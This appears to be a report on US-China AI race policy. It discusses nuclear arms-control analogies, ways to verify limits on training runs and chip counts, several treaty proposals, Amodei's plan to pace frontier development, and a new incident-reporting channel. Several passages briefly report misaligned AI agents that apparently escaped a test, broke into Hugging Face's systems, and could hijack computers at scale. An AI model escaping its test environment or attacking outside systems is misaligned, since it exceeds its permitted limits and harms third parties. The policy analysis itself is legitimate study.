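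Supporters of MAIM treat the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a model for an agreement not to protect AI projects from attack. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty almost 23 years after the first Soviet atomic test. By then both countries had submarines and reinforced silos that could survive a first strike, and each knew that the other had them.

The United States and the Soviet Union took a long time to agree that defences could be dangerous. In June 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile shields would provoke a larger arms race. Kosygin replied that defence was moral and attack was immoral. Formal talks began more than two years later. A Chinese or American leader might well give the same answer if asked to leave his country's data centres vulnerable to attack.

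The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 100 interceptor missiles at each of two sites, and the two governments cut this to one site each in 1974. Satellites could check compliance because the launchers and their radars were large and stayed in one place. Inspectors might also be able to count chips, but they could not count software improvements, which could make the same chips much more powerful. The treaty also left both countries free to add thousands of warheads over the next decade, and the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

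Some of the experts who developed the idea of stability had a stake in weapons research. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) discusses a history by Benjamin Wilson of Harvard, in which many experts advised the government, campaigned publicly for arms control and worked privately for weapons makers. Wilson calls the result a "doctrine of development without deployment", which sustained funding for research on weapons that the same experts opposed building. Their interests are a reason to examine their theory as closely as the claims of companies that profit from a race, though they do not make it false.

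The treaty shows that rivals can agree to stay vulnerable, which makes it the most encouraging precedent for MAIM. It is much less encouraging about timing, because if an intelligence explosion took a year or two, governments would have to invent and agree on the rules of AI deterrence far faster than the superpowers agreed on theirs. Nautilus quotes Oppenheimer's reply in 1965 to a question about talks with the Soviet Union to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He said they were 20 years too late and should have started the day after the first test.

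Rendall and colleagues argue that the absence of nuclear war has led governments to behave as if deterrence will work forever, when it is almost certain to fail eventually. Even if the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year since 1945, the world would have had about a 45 per cent chance of avoiding one for 80 years. This record is therefore weak evidence that nuclear deterrence is safe, and even weaker evidence that an untested version based on sabotage would be.

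### Whether to use the analogy at all

Hatz gives the most careful defence of the analogy. She accepts that AI and nuclear weapons differ greatly, but finds that researchers mostly use nuclear history for concepts such as deterrence, for warnings about what fails, and to show that governments have seriously considered radical proposals before, rather than as a template. Even the differences can be informative, because working out why nuclear-style inspections would fail for software shows what a better inspection would need to examine. This is a good reason to study the history, but it gives little support for copying nuclear policies.

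Hendrycks and colleagues claim a closer resemblance, and think that comparing AI to electricity or the printing press hides the danger to national security. They recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed harnessing atomic power as "moonshine", and that Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day, after reading Rutherford's remarks. The story is a fair warning against dismissing superintelligence as science fiction, but experts have also been right to dismiss many technologies, and those cases are rarely retold.

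The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. He sees little sign of an arms control agreement of the kind the Cold War rivals eventually reached. The race among companies has no nuclear counterpart, because American companies did not compete to sell the bomb.

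Other writers prefer a different nuclear comparison. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, likens AI to nuclear winter, in which damage spreads unpredictably through connected global systems. On that view AI could do great harm through disinformation and polarisation without any country winning a race or starting a war.

The Foreign Affairs article argues that the analogy overstates the success of nuclear governance, whose achievements are still disputed and could be undone. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. Gibbons also focuses on domestic rules. She wants oversight of every company, stricter security for tests, strict limits on recursive self-improvement, and possibly delays in releasing more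 capable models. She aims to give the American government time to deal with the dangers, and a race would take that time away.

### The comparison as a slogan

American officials seldom make these distinctions. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons reports. His department later posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*

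The slogan makes a peacetime policy sound like a war effort. A CAFE commentary on Trump's Genesis Mission points out that the original project built its bomb for a war Congress had declared, and that the government owned the bomb. The Genesis Mission relies on private partners whose commercial terms the government had not yet settled. The commentary objects that wartime language makes anyone who questions those terms seem naive about the threat from China. No one would doubt the patriotism of people who asked the same questions about a programme to build ordinary supercomputers.

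Tooze observes that people who invoke the Manhattan Project say less about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He adds that such analogies are usually consoling because the listener knows that the West won the Cold War, an outcome that seemed much less certain during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

A Chinese official who hears the name "Manhattan Project" would have reason to remember that the United States built the bomb in secret, hid it from an ally and used it on a city three weeks after testing it. If Washington applies the name to a programme that mostly gives scientists better computers, it may alarm Beijing as much as a real bid for superintelligence would, without gaining any lead.

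## Could Washington and Beijing agree to hold back?

A promise would not be enough to stop two governments that suspect each other this much, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium. Most people who want restraint agree that promises alone would fail. They propose agreements that each side could verify, but disagree about what to limit and how good the verification has to be.

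### Training runs, chips and automated research

Washington and Beijing would each want to know whether the other was carrying out a very large training run, how many AI chips it had, and how much of its AI research was automated. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) distinguishes methods of checking that a country can use alone from those that need its rival's consent. Satellites, spies and trade records need no consent, but they work best on large targets.

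An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second during training. A run of 10²⁷ operations, about twice the estimated total for xAI's Grok 4, would keep about 290,000 of these chips busy for 100 days and draw around 400 megawatts. A site that size would be easy to spot in satellite images. A run of 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took, would need only 290 chips for 100 days, few enough to fit in an ordinary server room.

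Inspectors would need equipment inside even the large site, because from outside, a data centre that is training a new model looks just like one "answering questions about recipes", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* They could measure the traffic between chips, because training has usually moved far more data between them than answering customers does. But in newer training methods a model produces huge numbers of trial answers, which looks much more like ordinary use. Inspectors could also require the operator to log what its chips do, then rerun random portions of the logged work on machines they trust. This would expose false entries, but not chips that the operator had left out of the log.

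An agreement would therefore depend heavily on counting chips. Only a few companies make the most advanced ones, so factory records give a starting figure, though smuggling makes it less reliable. Inspectors could also estimate the location of a suitably equipped chip by timing its reply to a signal. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. This would help inspectors find diverted chips, but not determine what the chips were computing.

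Small errors in counting chips could matter. If a country had the equivalent of two million H100s and inspectors missed 5 per cent of them, the 100,000 hidden chips could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about 290 days, or one of 10²⁴ in seven hours.

Automated research is the hardest of the three to check, because it runs on the same chips, and often the same models, that serve a company's paying customers. To check a figure like Anthropic's for the share of research its models lead, an outsider would need access to the company's staff and logs.

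In a 2025 RAND paper, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent layers of verification, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices, and programmes for whistleblowers. They concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI development, but that much of the technology still needed research. Sceptics are right that no complete system is ready, though the obstacles do not look permanent. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends both speeding up work on verification and extending America's lead over China, so a government that doubted China would ever agree could still fund the research.

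### What an inspection gives away

Arms control treaties are rare even though arms races are expensive. Katzke and Futerman take their explanation from political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that an inspection has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the country inspected. Someone inspecting an AI company might learn how it trains its models or get close enough to steal the model weights. A complete list of data centres would also be useful to a saboteur.

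According to other research that Katzke and Futerman cite, this trade-off is easiest to manage if inspectors can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and if the technology is not integrated into the economy and armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition, so Katzke and Futerman think a treaty covering all of it would probably fail. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence, because a project to build it would need the largest data centres, and neither the economy nor the armed forces could depend on it before it existed. Governments could keep military AI in separate buildings to protect other secrets.

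This describes a secret state project better than the present industry. Companies that hope to build superintelligence also sell each new model to the public, so inspectors would have to decide when an improved model counted as a forbidden project. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers learned to spread a training run across many sites or needed much less computation.

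One answer is a monitoring device that reports only whether a site is complying, but each government would have to trust that the other had not tampered with it. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chips, which the company denied installing. Regulators with such suspicions are unlikely to welcome an American chip designed to report on its owner.

### Where to draw the line

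Katzke and Futerman want a treaty against superintelligence projects, with separate agreements for autonomous drones, cyberweapons and biological weapons. Satellites would be used to detect construction, while whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips would provide further checks. They do not think a promise alone could bind a state that believed its survival was at stake. Verification would make cheating visible, and each year of compliance would make it easier for each side to trust the other the next year. In a trust dilemma, this could be enough even if the checks were imperfect.

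In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed capping computation at 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running it. The second cap would restrict how much work, including AI research, a finished system could do. He would enforce the limits partly through chips that stop working without regular authorisation. That would make cheating difficult as well as visible, but governments would first have to agree on who issues the authorisations.

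Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), all at MIRI, drafted the strictest of these proposals, an agreement led by the United States and China to prevent superintelligence until developers could build it safely. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Governments would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. The threshold is this low because a cluster of that size would need about five years to reach the banned level.

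| Proposal | What it limits | H100s needed to reach the training limit in 100 days | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | Projects to build superintelligence | No fixed limit | Telling a forbidden project from a commercial one |
| Aguirre | Computation for training and running a model | About 290,000 | Agreeing who controls the chips |
| Scher and colleagues | Training runs and dangerous research | About 290 | Finding small clusters and secret research |

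A low limit leaves a wider margin before anyone reaches superintelligence, but it also gives a cheat a larger relative advantage. Under a limit of 10²⁴ operations, the 100,000 hidden chips in the earlier example could train a model with over a thousand times the permitted computation in a year. Under Aguirre's higher cap, the same chips could barely exceed the limit in that time. Aschenbrenner's warning that a single cheat would gain a monopoly under disarmament therefore applies more strongly to the stricter treaty.

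Better algorithms would weaken any fixed limit on computation. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, slightly more than GPT-4 used. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. A few researchers can develop an algorithm without many chips, so enforcing this ban would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence rather than chip counts. The ban would also restrict what scientists may study, which democracies would find hard to accept.

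A simpler idea in Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* is for the two countries to limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. Each could check the other's construction fairly well from space, though newer chips would get more computation from the same electricity. The countries' unequal starting points would make agreement harder. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing at roughly 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent. A freeze would preserve that five-to-one advantage, much as the Baruch Plan would have left the Soviet Union behind. If each country instead added as much as China has now, the ratio would fall to three to one, and Washington would give up part of its lead.

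### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

In September 2026 Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. AI company employees had published an open letter about pacing at the end of July. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun said that letter and the Hugging Face attack set off the autumn's debate.

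He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He had also seen from the Hugging Face attack what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

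Amodei had seen little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks current models can. He believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, provided that developers used the time for safety research. Training would continue throughout. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

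1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, access similar to an employee's. They check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compares them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need government help, because competition law may forbid some of these agreements.
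3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the agreements the co-founder has in mind with China. The first would ban AI assistance for biological weapons. The second would cover testing of powerful models before release, and the third would set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. The last and most ambitious is a full pause, which he considers unlikely because it would be hard to verify.

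The plan depends on China not taking the lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that Chinese projects might ignore the dangers of misalignment or, if they avoided those dangers, "militarily dominate democracies". Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as their lead allows. He also wants to use chip controls and measures against theft and distillation to keep that lead "as large as possible" (TechRadar, *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*).

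This condition leaves little room for the delay he wants. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that, in a second essay that November, he wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If they took two years to make one year's progress while Chinese companies continued at full speed, they would lose 12 months. Even the shorter delay he asks for could therefore use up the whole lead. He hopes to widen the lead over the next three to five years and then negotiate, but he expects the dangerous swarms much sooner.

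*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed American legislation that would include a speed limit. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei wanted a wait of 60 to 90 days before a newly trained frontier model could help build the next one. Anthropic had already imposed a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety research, and had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The New Indian Express complained that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside, the way satellites counted missiles for the SALT treaties. A waiting period partly answers this complaint because inspectors would only have to count days, though they would still need to be inside the company to do it.

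### The objections

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the September essay within two days. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", the New Indian Express reports, and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Rendall and colleagues quote the slogan behind his policy, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports Trump's argument that the United States must not lose its lead over China. That argument counts against the United States slowing down alone, but it would not rule out an agreement that slowed both countries equally, unless Trump also wanted the lead to grow. American voters may be more willing to slow down, since 64 per cent of adults in an AP-NORC poll cited by josefely thought AI was developing too fast.

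Other critics distrust the AI companies that call for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition is dangerous but does not want the industry to regulate itself, least of all under the company he thinks is winning. A Fudan University page, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), had noted that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, days after it reportedly filed to sell shares to the public. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, whom Freedom Bunker quotes, fears that costly rules would protect established companies from new ones. These are good reasons for public officials to write the rules and choose the evaluators, but they do not show that the danger is small.

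The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, saw the plan as an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei's conditions make that interpretation easy, since he asks China to cooperate while trying to widen the gap. Another reason for suspicion is that Anthropic had reportedly placed engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Ryan wants a United Nations process to develop the verification methods, so that one coalition doesn't set the terms for everyone else.

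A model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, summarised in the New Indian Express, includes an outcome called "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it. In the model, this can be avoided if the country behind becomes more afraid of catastrophe, but cutting its supply of chips does not have the same effect. By the newspaper's count, Amodei gave three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing, which would matter more if the model is right.

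### The incident channel

In November 2024 the two governments made a narrower agreement that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. By September 2026, according to the Korea Times, the US Treasury and Chinese economic planners were also discussing financial stability and the misuse of AI by criminals and other hostile groups. The newspaper called for the talks to cover loss of control over AI as well.

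On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". It said both sides had agreed to that name. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", although Beijing also said it valued Washington's use of the term "super intelligence", Reuters reported. The difference matters because talks about AI could be limited to fraud and trade, leaving out recursive self-improvement and loss of control, which talks about superintelligence would naturally cover.

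The channel could be useful without slowing anyone down. If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese company, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Washington could tell Beijing that it was an accident before Beijing treated it as an attack. Beijing would still have to believe the message, and the channel gives it no way to check. Trump also did not present the channel as a first step towards restraint. The day after the announcement, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

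The governments planned another exchange by November. At the end of November, Amodei applauded the hotline and the White House's encouragement of further cooperation, but he still cited the American fact sheet from September.
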